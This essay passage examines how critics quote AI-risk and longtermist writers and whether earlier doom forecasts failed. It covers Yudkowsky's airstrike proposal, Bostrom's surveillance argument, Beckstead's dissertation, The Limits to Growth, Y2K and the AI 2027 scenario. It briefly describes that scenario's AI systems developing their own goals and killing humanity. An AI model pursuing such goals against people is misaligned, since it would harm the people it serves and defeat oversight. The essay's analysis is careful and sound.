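Some of the most damaging quotations that critics use against warners are accurate. The words are disturbing, and the dispute is over what they commit the writer to. Suppose a doctor writes, "If the infection reaches the bone, the surgeon should take off the leg." Anyone who quotes only the last seven words quotes the doctor accurately but gives a false idea of the doctor's view. Four questions help to find what a quotation leaves out.

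1. Does the writer assert the claim or only consider it? Philosophers spend much of their time working out what follows from views they don't hold.
2. Is the claim conditional, and does the writer think the condition holds?
3. Who is supposed to act? The doctor wants a surgeon to operate, not a worried relative.
4. Does the writer still hold the view?

The answers can also count against the writer. A condition is little protection for someone who believes it holds.

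### Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

On 29 March 2023 TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning the AI industry for some twenty years. The open letter that Russell signed had just called for a six-month pause in training, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a falling cap on the computing power anyone may use, and a record of every sale of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. If a country "outside the agreement" was building a large cluster of them, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI "above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers should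 be willing to "run some risk" of such an exchange.

Yudkowsky's article returned to the news in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The podcaster Liron Shapira, a member of the campaign group PauseAI, said in an episode recorded that week that the attacker had joined the group's chat server and posted about thirty messages. By his account, other members firmly rejected the attacker's hints about taking matters into his own hands. Shapira invited anyone who traced the attack to Yudkowsky's article to debate him. Steven Balik, an activist short seller, accepted and said that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff". Shapira also recalled that in 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen seized on the word "airstrikes" and declared the whole movement violent. Shapira was speaking from memory, so anyone quoting Andreessen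 would need to find his original words.

Yudkowsky certainly asserted the proposal, introducing it as "what would actually need to be done". It calls for an airstrike only if a country builds the forbidden cluster, and it makes sense only if superhuman AI, built under anything like present conditions, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky believes it would, so the second condition doesn't soften the proposal much. He did not withdraw the plan in the notes he added on 30 and 31 March, although he said he didn't expect anyone to adopt it.

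The third question matters most after an attack on a private house. In the article, states use force under an agreement they have announced in advance. Yudkowsky nowhere suggests that a private person should attack anyone. "He calls for violence" is true if violence includes military air strikes, but in that sense it is also true of anyone who wants soldiers to enforce a treaty. Readers who see the phrase in a story about a petrol bomb will take it to mean violence by private individuals, and in that sense it is false.

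Yudkowsky drew this distinction himself in the note of 30 March. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about the force so that people could object that his plan wasn't worth it. He thought that calling a treaty "violence" might "even encourage actual terrorism". Whether his article encouraged terrorism is a separate causal question. Someone who reads that everyone is going to die may decide on his own to use violence, and a critic can blame warners for ignoring that danger without claiming that they called for an attack.

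Yudkowsky's critics are right that his article proposes strikes on countries that never signed the treaty, a point his defenders tend to blur. Shapira's defence was that "he was just talking about a treaty" and that somebody has to do something about countries that violate it, but a country that never signed a treaty cannot violate it. A commenter in the forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* made this point, writing that the plan "goes considerably beyond" a treaty backed by enforcement. Yudkowsky conceded on 31 March that most agreements bind only those who sign them and that his proposal was "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. The concession also weakens his appeal to lawful force, because a government that never signed the treaty, unlike a citizen who breaks the law, is not bound by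 the rule being enforced.

The nuclear passage is harder to judge. Yudkowsky complained that people had accused him of proposing nuclear strikes. He said that he meant conventional strikes, even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The article's wording supports him. But when he quoted his own sentence in the note, he left out the part that ranks preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, marking the cut with an ellipsis.

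That ranking is the basis of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, whose headline is closer to Yudkowsky's article than his note might suggest. Nothing in the headline implies that he wants to launch nuclear weapons, but the preference sounds mad without his reason, which the headline omits. He expects the AI to kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war might leave survivors, and this is the difference that Parfit thought so important. Vice's article is less fair than its headline. It contrasts the "hypothetical possibility" that AI will kill people with the "likelihood" that Yudkowsky's plan would cause a nuclear war, but Yudkowsky had called extinction the most likely result of building such an AI and had written of "some risk" of a nuclear exchange.

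Critics can show that Yudkowsky's proposal is alarming by summarising it accurately. He wants an alliance of states to ban large AI training runs everywhere and to bomb data centres that violate the ban, even in countries that never agreed to it and at some risk of nuclear war.

### Bostrom and the freedom tags

Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been harmless or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a way for almost anyone to make a deadly virus at home. The hypothesis, quoted in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has first left the "semi-anarchic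 default condition". Bostrom uses this term for roughly today's world, where the police can't stop every crime in advance and no global authority can stop every state.

Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" to show what leaving that condition might involve. As Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, described it, people would wear necklace-like "freedom tags" with cameras pointing in several directions. AI systems at "freedom centers" would monitor the footage and alert human officers to anything suspicious.

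Futurism wrote that Bostrom "argues that mass government surveillance will be necessary" to stop humanity from destroying itself with its own technology. Bostrom's claim was conditional. A commenter under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, who thought critics often misread Bostrom on this subject, pointed out that he called such surveillance necessary only given a particular kind of black ball, a biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions.

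The same commenter quoted a passage that partly supports the critics. Bostrom wrote that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers, and that this is "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions". He added that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger this reason becomes, roughly in proportion. By this rule, someone who gives the hypothesis a 20 per cent chance has about ten times as strong a reason to want surveillance as someone who gives it 2 per cent.

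A person can give a reason for something without recommending it. A low price is a considerable reason to buy a house beside an airport, but a sensible buyer may still refuse because of the noise. Bostrom went on to discuss the drawbacks, and Cherwell quotes him as conceding that mass surveillance and global governance have "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". But he also said that he was "just pointing out" that these might be the only ways to survive a black ball. That understates the paper, in which he asserted that there is a considerable reason to bring surveillance about.

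*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, describes Bostrom's position fairly accurately when it says he argues that "to the extent that the VWH is true, we should consider" surveillance. "Bostrom advocates mass surveillance" overstates that position, and "Bostrom was only running a thought experiment" understates it. Because the essay keeps the condition, its objections apply to Bostrom's actual argument. One objection is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If so, the hypothesis is less probable, and under Bostrom's own condition the case for surveillance is weaker.

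### Greaves and MacAskill on the first hundred years

The other two disputes concern longtermism, the view that affecting the far future is a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a September 2019 working paper, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill defended a stronger version, in which effects on the very long run are the most important feature of our actions. They wrote that anyone weighing actions can "in the first instance often simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They added that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

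vmasrani, in *Against Longtermism*, described this as a philosophy on which "one should simply ignore the consequences" of actions within that period. "Can" has become "should", and both "often" and "in the first instance" have gone. On the other hand, vmasrani printed the original passage directly underneath, so any reader could see the changes.

The lost qualifiers describe a shortcut, which rests on simple arithmetic. Call the first *t* years the short run, and let the future end after *T* years. If one action does better than another by ΔS a year on average in the short run and by ΔL a year afterwards, the total difference between them is

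*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL.

Greaves and MacAskill count the first 100 years as the short run and suppose a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts a billion years. That chance alone adds 10 million expected years, which is 100,000 times as long as the short run. An action that does one unit more good per year for a century gains 100 units, while another that does only a ten-thousandth of a unit more per year over the 10 million expected years gains 1,000. An evaluator can therefore shortlist actions by their far-future effects alone, then use their near-term effects to choose among them.

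The shortcut works only if people can predict and influence the far future well enough to give ΔL a value worth multiplying. Greaves and MacAskill called this the main gap between their first, rough argument and a proof, and they spent the next section of the paper trying to fill it. A critic who disputes that section is addressing a step where the argument might fail. The complaint that "they tell us to ignore the next thousand years" is only a loose description of the argument's conclusion.

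The loose report still contains a good deal of truth. The line was not careless wording, because the paper's original abstract, quoted in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, says that "we can often simply ignore shorter-run effects" and omits "in the first instance". Pointing out that the claim is conditional is also a weak defence of the paper. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Torres quoted the paper without its framing assumption of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. But Greaves and MacAskill wrote that they adopted their simplifying assumptions "mainly for elegance of exposition", and argued that their conclusion survives without them. They also defended a second thesis, about what people ought to do, so they were not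 merely ranking outcomes.

The main example of a decision-maker in the 2019 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" is a philanthropist named Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to do the most good with it, whatever the cause. Greaves and MacAskill thought the argument extended to "a wide class" of other decisions but did not claim that it covered all of them.

Answering the fourth question requires the later version, the June 2021 revision. Greaves and MacAskill no longer use the sentence about ignoring effects in the passage where they define their thesis. They say there that an evaluator can find the best or nearly best options by looking "in the first instance only" at far-future effects, which keeps the shortcut but states it more mildly. They add that they do not believe near-future benefits are "small in any absolute sense", and their benchmark is a mosquito-net programme that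 saves a life for about $4,000. Their central comparison also now concerns far-future benefits available "without net near-future harm", so someone has to look at the near future at least to rule out harm.

It would be wrong to call this a retraction. *The Case for Strong Longtermism June 2021 Update*, a reader's list of the main changes, says the new definition does "pretty much the same job as the old" and doesn't mention the missing sentence. Greaves and MacAskill are responsible for the word "ignore", which was their own, so critics may still quote the line if they give its date and mention that the 2019 paper had "Work in Progress" on its title page.

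### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

The most painful of these quotations comes from Beckstead's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, which argues that what matters most, from a global perspective, is how our actions affect the path our descendants take over millions of years or more. In one of his early examples of how this might change people's priorities, he wrote that saving lives in poor countries may have much smaller "ripple effects" than saving lives in rich ones, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. It therefore seemed "more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

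*The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, which Torres published in Current Affairs in 2021, uses a passage from Beckstead's dissertation. According to the *Response* essay, Torres quoted three sentences and claimed that they could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy. The essayist calls this a "particularly egregious example of selective quotation". Torres, whose work on Pinker's quotations appeared in 2019, had once been a longtermist. *Against longtermism* mentions that Torres had published a whole book defending the general idea, and calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". By 2023, Current Affairs was introducing Torres as a prominent public critic of the movement in *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*.

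This accusation is easy to test because the dissertation is available, and the pages around the passage narrow its meaning. Beckstead said at the start that by "important" he meant only good or bad for the world in its consequences. He set aside questions of justice, of special obligations and of how much one generation should sacrifice for another. The difference he saw between the two lives lies in their effects on other people. He introduced his examples by saying that if the best ways to shape the far future are broad, such as better education, rather than targeted, such as deflecting an asteroid, then people need to find out which causes have the largest ripple effects. He said that nobody yet knew the answer and that he would not try to work it out in the dissertation. He did not have "great confidence" even in his main thesis.

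None of this retracts the sentence. Just before it, Beckstead applied the same reasoning to factory farming and wrote that he now considered animal suffering there less important, relative to other problems, than he used to, "because I accept the future-shaping argument". So he was speaking for himself. He seems more tentative in the whole chapter than in the quotation, but he still seems to have found the claim plausible. The charge that Torres quoted him selectively therefore mostly fails.

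Although the essayist's complaint is about quotation, their own report of the passage is looser than Torres's quotation. The essayist says Beckstead finds it plausible that a life in a rich country is "potentially more instrumentally important". "Instrumentally" is a fair gloss, but "potentially" replaces Beckstead's "substantially". The essayist also misquotes Beckstead's "other things being equal" as "all else being equal", though this doesn't change the meaning.

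A better part of the reply is that other things are not equal. A donation saves far more lives in a poor country than in a rich one, so someone could accept Beckstead's sentence and still send all their spare money to poor countries. Beckstead seems to have done something like this. The essayist reports that Beckstead joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, founded its first group in the United States, and gave away thousands of dollars while living on about $20,000 a year as a student. MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) confirms that he had been the organisation's director of research. His record shows what he thought followed in practice, but it doesn't change the sentence, and he could have prevented much of the trouble by mentioning the difference in cost when he wrote it.

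The label "white supremacy" is a separate issue. In the discussion of *A Harmful Idea*, a commenter who appears to be Torres urges readers to give Beckstead's whole chapter to a professor who studies white supremacy, and reports reaching the conclusion that way. Offering the whole chapter is a good answer to a charge of selective quotation. Another participant replied that the term is loaded and leads people to talk past each other, because some hear an accusation of belonging to the Ku Klux Klan when the speaker means helping to keep an unjust system going.

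Torres has an arguable case for the phrase in the second sense, since a policy of favouring lives in productive economies would mostly benefit countries that are already rich, many of them largely white, whatever Beckstead intended. The passage doesn't support the charge in the first sense, because Beckstead does not mention race and his reasoning would rank a life in Japan above one in Moldova. Most readers of a magazine will take the phrase in the first sense unless the writer tells them otherwise. Critics can object to the passage without using the phrase, since Beckstead made the importance of rescuing someone depend partly on how productive their country is, which many people will find repugnant.

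### Other charges against Torres

Two more charges in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* concern quotations from Bostrom, and both look better founded. Torres quoted a sentence in which Bostrom gives the top four places on a list of priorities to reducing existential risk, but left out its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". The omission presents a statement about what one theory implies as Bostrom's own view. The essayist adds that Bostrom isn't even a consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results. Still, Torres could have made much the same point honestly. Beckstead's dissertation quotes a later paper in which Bostrom wrote, in his own voice, that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting from impersonal concern for all of humanity. That claim is also conditional, but many people who are not utilitarians would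 sometimes meet the condition.

In the other case, Torres quoted Bostrom's description of a disaster from which humanity might recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", and offered it as evidence that longtermists care little about such disasters. As the essayist quotes it, Bostrom's next sentence says that perhaps we should view both a collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Bostrom's joke is still in poor taste, but if the essayist's quotation is accurate, Torres left out the sentence in which Bostrom addressed that inference.

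Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes a broader complaint about Torres's name for a group of ideas including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. It accuses Torres of writing as if anyone who holds one of these ideas holds them all, when many people worry about advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism. This is another example of De Morgan's composite opponent, and the remedy is to name a person who holds all of the ideas.

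Torres's side has a similar complaint about the defenders. The *Response* essay bases longtermism on the ideas that future people have moral worth, that there could be a great many of them, and that our actions affect how well they live. In another part of the *Harmful Idea* discussion, a comment objects that this is misleading, because in the stronger versions "improving" the world means creating as many future people as possible, including simulated ones. *Response to Torres “The Case Against Longtermism”* answers that the argument doesn't need simulated people, since trillions of ordinary ones could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. That answers the point about simulations, but not the complaint that the description leaves out the aim of creating more people. Someone can care a great deal about how future people fare and see no reason to bring more of them into existence,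 a view Beckstead argues against in a chapter of his dissertation.

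## Checking claims that earlier warnings proved false

People have predicted the end of civilisation many times, and civilisation is still here. Critics often infer that today's warnings won't come true either. Ben Landau-Taylor makes a version of this argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay in Palladium. He goes through nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming before turning to AI, and remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

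The strength of an argument based on a list of failed warnings depends on whether each warning failed, so a reader should check them one at a time. The reader should find each prediction in the forecaster's own words and note its date, any conditions and its stated probability. If the date has passed, the conditions held and the disaster did not happen, the prediction failed. But the warning may have led people to prevent the disaster, the date may not have arrived yet, or the forecaster may never have said what the critic reports.

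A prevented disaster is hard to tell from a false alarm, because in both cases nothing happens. The most useful evidence comes from places where people ignored the warning.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) used a computer model to study how population, industry, food, resources and pollution might affect one another up to 2100. It was written for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and industrialists. Many people now remember it as the book that said the oil would run out.

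Accounts of *The Limits to Growth* disagree about when the book supposedly predicted that oil would run out. A Foreign Affairs article, quoted in Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth*, claims the book said that "only 550 billion barrels of oil remained" and that they would be gone by 1990. In France, people often hear that it predicted the end of oil for 2000, according to a discussion of the book titled *The limits to growth*.

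Both dates can be traced to one row of a table. Meadows and colleagues gave the world's known oil reserves as 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at the current rate of use. But use was growing by about 3.9 per cent a year, so they also calculated how long the oil would last if that growth continued. Let the first year's use be one unit, so that reserves of *s* years are *s* units. If use grows at a rate *r*, the total used after *t* years is (e^(*rt*) − 1)/*r*. The oil runs out when this equals *s*, which gives

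*t* = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*.

With *s* = 31 and *r* = 0.039, the answer is about 20 years. The table also has a column for reserves five times as large. For that column, *s* is 5 × 31 = 155, which gives about 50 years.

| Assumption about oil | Years of supply | End date, counting from 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Known reserves, constant use | 31 | 2001 |
| Known reserves, use growing 3.9% a year | 20 | 1990 |
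| Five times known reserves, use growing 3.9% a year | 50 | 2020 |

The American critics' date matches the second line, and the date in the French version roughly matches the first. Both versions omit the third line, and 550 billion is not the book's figure for reserves.

Meadows and colleagues warned readers not to treat such sums as forecasts. They wrote that the real supply would depend on "factors much more complicated", including prices, mining technology and substitutes. Their main example, chromium, shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Known reserves would last 420 years at constant use and 95 years at growing use, or 154 years at growing use if reserves were five times as large. In a more detailed model, where rising prices made people use less, chromium lasted 125 years. The French discussion compares this with oil companies, which in 2000 declared reserves equal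 to about 40 years of consumption. Nobody says that they were predicting the end of oil in 2040.

Still, the table did make a conditional prediction. Meadows and colleagues described the growth-adjusted figure as the "probable lifetime of each resource" if growth continued, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth". Oil has outlasted all three figures in its row, so anyone who had planned on its "probable lifetime" would have been badly misled. One reason is that consumption didn't keep growing at 3.9 per cent a year. At that rate, the world would have been using about 280 million barrels a day by 2020, but it actually uses roughly 100 million.

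The book instead mainly predicts that if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continues unchanged, the world will reach its limits within a hundred years, most probably leading to a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industry. In the model's first run, resource shortages cause the collapse. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources, pollution caused it, so showing that there is plenty of oil does not answer the argument.

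Meadows and colleagues' main prediction was that growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", assuming "no major change in the present system". A critic can't yet say that this prediction failed either, because it runs until about 2072. The condition also makes it hard to test. If growth went on, a defender could point to pollution laws, smaller families or expensive oil, since each might count as a major change.

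### Mass famine and the end of Europe

Critics have better examples than the oil table. Landau-Taylor recalls in Palladium that the zoologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* popularised the theory that overpopulation would cause mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. There were terrible famines that decade, but no worldwide starvation or social collapse. Food is far more abundant today, according to Landau-Taylor.

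Ehrlich's defenders could reply that better farming averted the famine. Even in 1972, Meadows and colleagues noted that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops, was raising harvests in poorer countries. But the reply helps Ehrlich only if he made his forecast conditional, for example by saying "unless harvests rise". If he presented the famine as settled, he ought to have foreseen the rising harvests. Anyone who wants to use the reply can check Ehrlich's own text for such a condition.

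Landau-Taylor quotes a prediction from 1932 that failed even more clearly, because it was not hedged. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that when the next war came European civilisation would be wiped out, "as it will be", above all by air power. War came seven years later. It killed around 7 per cent of Europe's people, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, and bombers wrecked many cities, but European civilisation survived.

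A failed forecast like this counts most against the forecaster and the method behind it. Landau-Taylor says that Ehrlich later became one of the chief organisers of the campaign to spread the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. The failed famine forecast is a reason to examine this later claim with extra care, but not to reject it unexamined. Landau-Taylor does examine it, pointing out that smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere much faster than the models implied. These observations are evidence about nuclear winter, but the fact that none has happened is not, because there has been no nuclear war to cause one.

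### Y2K

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a program might read the year as 1900 and crash. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker lists what people were told to expect: lost bank balances, stuck lifts, falling planes, melting reactors and missiles leaving their silos. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Nothing happened at midnight, and Pinker concludes that the threat was "barely more serious than the lettering on the sidewalk prophet's sandwich board".

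He attributes the predictions to "tech-savvy authorities" and gives President Bill Clinton as his example. But in the words he quotes, Clinton says only that the problem is urgent and that nobody can close their eyes to it as they would at a frightening film. Clinton predicts none of the disasters on the list. Somebody else may have predicted them, but a critic would need to quote that person.

Pinker's note cites a short New York Times article and the accompanying Retro Report video. Torres compared both with Pinker's text in the *Detailed Critique*. The article says that "a lot was overblown" but that "there were also legitimate concerns". It adds that lessons from the Y2K work helped the financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The video reports the Senate's finding that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 per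 cent. Pinker omits all of this. The video partly supports him on embedded chips, saying that most needed no repair.

Pinker's own evidence is better than his use of the source. He writes that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. He compares the programmers who took the credit to a man selling elephant repellent, who can always point out that there are no elephants around. Looking at the unprepared is the right way to tell a false alarm from a prevented disaster, but the unprepared may have had less to repair. Pinker himself says that many of the old programs were running on the mainframes of large institutions, and small shops don't have mainframes. Comparing large banks that fixed their systems with large banks that did not would settle the matter.

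Some of the Y2K alarm was clearly false, and some of the repairs probably prevented real trouble. Pinker goes on to say that Y2K doesn't show that every warning is a false alarm, only that people are prone to "techno-apocalyptic delusions". That conclusion is consistent with the legitimate concerns his source describes, but the line about the sandwich board isn't.

### Forecasts that grew in the retelling

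In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive the century at no better than fifty-fifty. People can misreport this as an even chance that humanity will die out. A civilisation can collapse and leave billions of people alive, and Rees's odds depended on what people did with their new technologies. His estimate also covers the period to the end of the century, so nobody can say yet that it has proved false.

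Retellings of *AI 2027* went further. An Inc. magazine article, reposted on a blog as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), said that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027" and that he and his co-authors "are going back on their predictions". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

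April 2027 is wrong even as a summary of the scenario, in which AI systems advance from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027 and the killing comes three years later.

It is also wrong to treat the story's dates as a firm forecast. Its authors considered 2027 the mode, or most likely year, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their medians, or even-odds dates, were later. The mode and median can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less. 2027 is then the mode, even though the forecaster sees an 85 per cent chance that AGI will arrive in some other year or never.

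According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved later by roughly two and a half years, to the end of 2030, and Lifland's by roughly three and a half, to the start of 2035. Newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the old mode with new figures based on medians. The project published a further update in April 2026, which is the better source for its current views.

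The caveats were published with the scenario. Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, said that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that other authors' medians were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile" fast one, meaning that the team saw about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. A footnote in the scenario also explained the choice of year.

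The authors are still partly to blame. They put the year in the title, which is all that many people will read, and the explanation in a footnote. They admit that they did not report their old medians "very prominently", and they have since added a clarification to the foreword. The level of detail may also have misled readers. In August 2026, Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had given only perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story, and that any exact guess about such goals is unlikely to be right. A vivid scenario contains many such guesses, and readers can easily mistake it for a confident prediction.

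Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also publicly graded their own predictions, which few people who forecast catastrophe do. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that, on the predictions that could be measured, progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. They had expected the leading AI company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now put the lead at two months or less. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion.

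At 65 per cent of the pace, the scenario would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, which warrants some suspicion. But they published a spreadsheet with every measured prediction, and they chose the harsher of two summaries, since a plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent. The larger limitation is that they could grade only predictions about money, computing power, coding and the early behaviour of AI systems. Even a perfect score on these would not have shown that AI is going to kill anyone, and a poor score would mostly move the argument's timeline later.

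### What a record of failed warnings can show

Some of Landau-Taylor's examples don't belong in a list of failed warnings. He says *The Limits to Growth* warned of running out of chromium, but the shortest lifetime Meadows and colleagues calculated for it is 95 years, which ends in 2065. His other example, aluminium, is fairer, because even the 55-year estimate, which assumed five times the known reserves, has expired. He credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving pollution, yet he also says that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s, at considerable expense. This sounds like people dealing with a real danger after being warned about it.

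Baldwin and Ehrlich remain, and a longer search would find others like them. How much a run of failures proves depends on how confident the forecasters were. To take invented figures, if seven independent warnings each had a 90 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of all seven failing would be one in ten million, so anyone who had claimed such odds was almost certainly overconfident. If each had a 10 per cent chance, all seven would fail about 48 per cent of the time. Seven failures are therefore a strong reason to distrust an eighth person who says that doom is nearly certain, but a weak reason to distrust one who puts it at 10 per cent.

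The calculation also assumes that the seven warnings are comparable and that nobody picked them because they failed. Critics usually do pick failed warnings, though some warnings have come true. Epidemiologists warned for years of a global pandemic, and one arrived in 2020. Landau-Taylor himself credits some interwar writers with foreseeing that bombers would attack cities. On comparability, Torres complains that Pinker switches between scientists and religious prophets, whose warnings rest on entirely different evidence. We can infer very little about a climate model's reliability from failed predictions based on the Book of Revelation.

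Landau-Taylor's best argument is that people who warn of a technological apocalypse keep jumping from the claim that it is possible in principle to the claim that it will happen soon. He thinks the jump escapes notice because the public wants such stories (Zencey said something similar about their seductiveness). The history of the oil figures supports him. They went wrong partly because Meadows and colleagues extended an exponential trend for decades, and the trend changed. People who forecast the arrival of superintelligence by extending trends in computing power or test scores are making the same kind of assumption. A critic can fairly ask them what might slow those trends, and how much later their dates would then be.

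He also complains that the most careful forecasters speak only of scenarios and possibilities, and so "are never publicly proven wrong". The complaint is reasonable, since someone who only ever says "might" risks nothing and earns no credit for avoiding error. The remedy is to ask for dates and probabilities. But the complaint conflicts with the rest of the essay, because forecasts that nobody has proved wrong can't also be examples of failed forecasts.

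Landau-Taylor's conclusion is more modest than his opening suggests. He allows that technology may destroy civilisation one day, accepts that its power to destroy keeps growing, and recommends judging predictions "on their technical merits". Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, take a similar view of AI. They are sceptical of the more extreme warnings and say they have no special knowledge of the technology. Their experience has taught them to examine "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes", together with the assumptions and the mathematics. Past failed predictions are therefore a better reason to examine a new warning closely than to dismiss it.

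If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back over history will therefore find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or large. Similarly, if you ask people who have played Russian roulette whether they survived, they will all say yes, and their answers don't show how many chambers were loaded. Torres quotes Milan Ćirković, Bostrom's co-editor on *Global Catastrophic Risks*, who calls it a fallacy to stop worrying about existential disasters on the grounds that "none has happened in the last thousand or even million years".

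People who warn of extinction can easily make too much of this point. It weakens one reason for thinking the risk of extinction is low, but gives no reason to think the risk is high. It also doesn't excuse failed forecasts of smaller disasters. If the famine Ehrlich predicted had come, or if bombers had ended European civilisation, billions of people elsewhere would have lived to write about it, so critics can fairly give both failed forecasts full weight.

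## Checking claims about motive and distraction

Some critics ask why people make the argument rather than whether it is right. They say the warnings are advertising, a religion in disguise, or a distraction from harm AI is already doing. A reader can check these claims too, but they are about people and institutions, so proving one would not show whether AI is dangerous.

All three were common in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him writing on X that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on giving AI systems the goals people intend, agreed and estimated the chance of extinction within ten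 years at above 10 per cent. A third researcher there, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg also points out that repetition can spread a claim whether or not it is true, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike.

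### When a motive matters

Suppose a roofer says your roof will fall in before winter. If you can't inspect it yourself, you have only the roofer's word, and it matters that the roofer would be paid for the repair. But if the roofer shows you a photograph of a cracked beam, you can ask another builder about it, and the bill has no bearing on whether the beam is cracked.

Coxon's posts are mostly testimony, like the roofer's word. He reported what his colleagues believe, which he was well placed to know, so his honesty matters. To conclude from their belief that the danger is real, a reader also needs either their reasons or some trust in their judgement. Axios asked for trust, arguing that it would be "reckless" to ignore people who see unreleased models, while admitting that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise". A reader who trusts the insiders on this basis has good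 reason to ask what they stand to gain.

Grace's premises and Bostrom's book are more like the photograph, since anyone can examine them. For such cases, Price (2024) recommends in *Big bang, low bar* that people deciding about a risk ignore attacks on a whistleblower's motives unless those attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. He was criticising a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that compared talk of AI doom to a magician's sleight of hand and said such talk benefits technology firms. It may well benefit them, but firms can also profit from warnings about a real risk.

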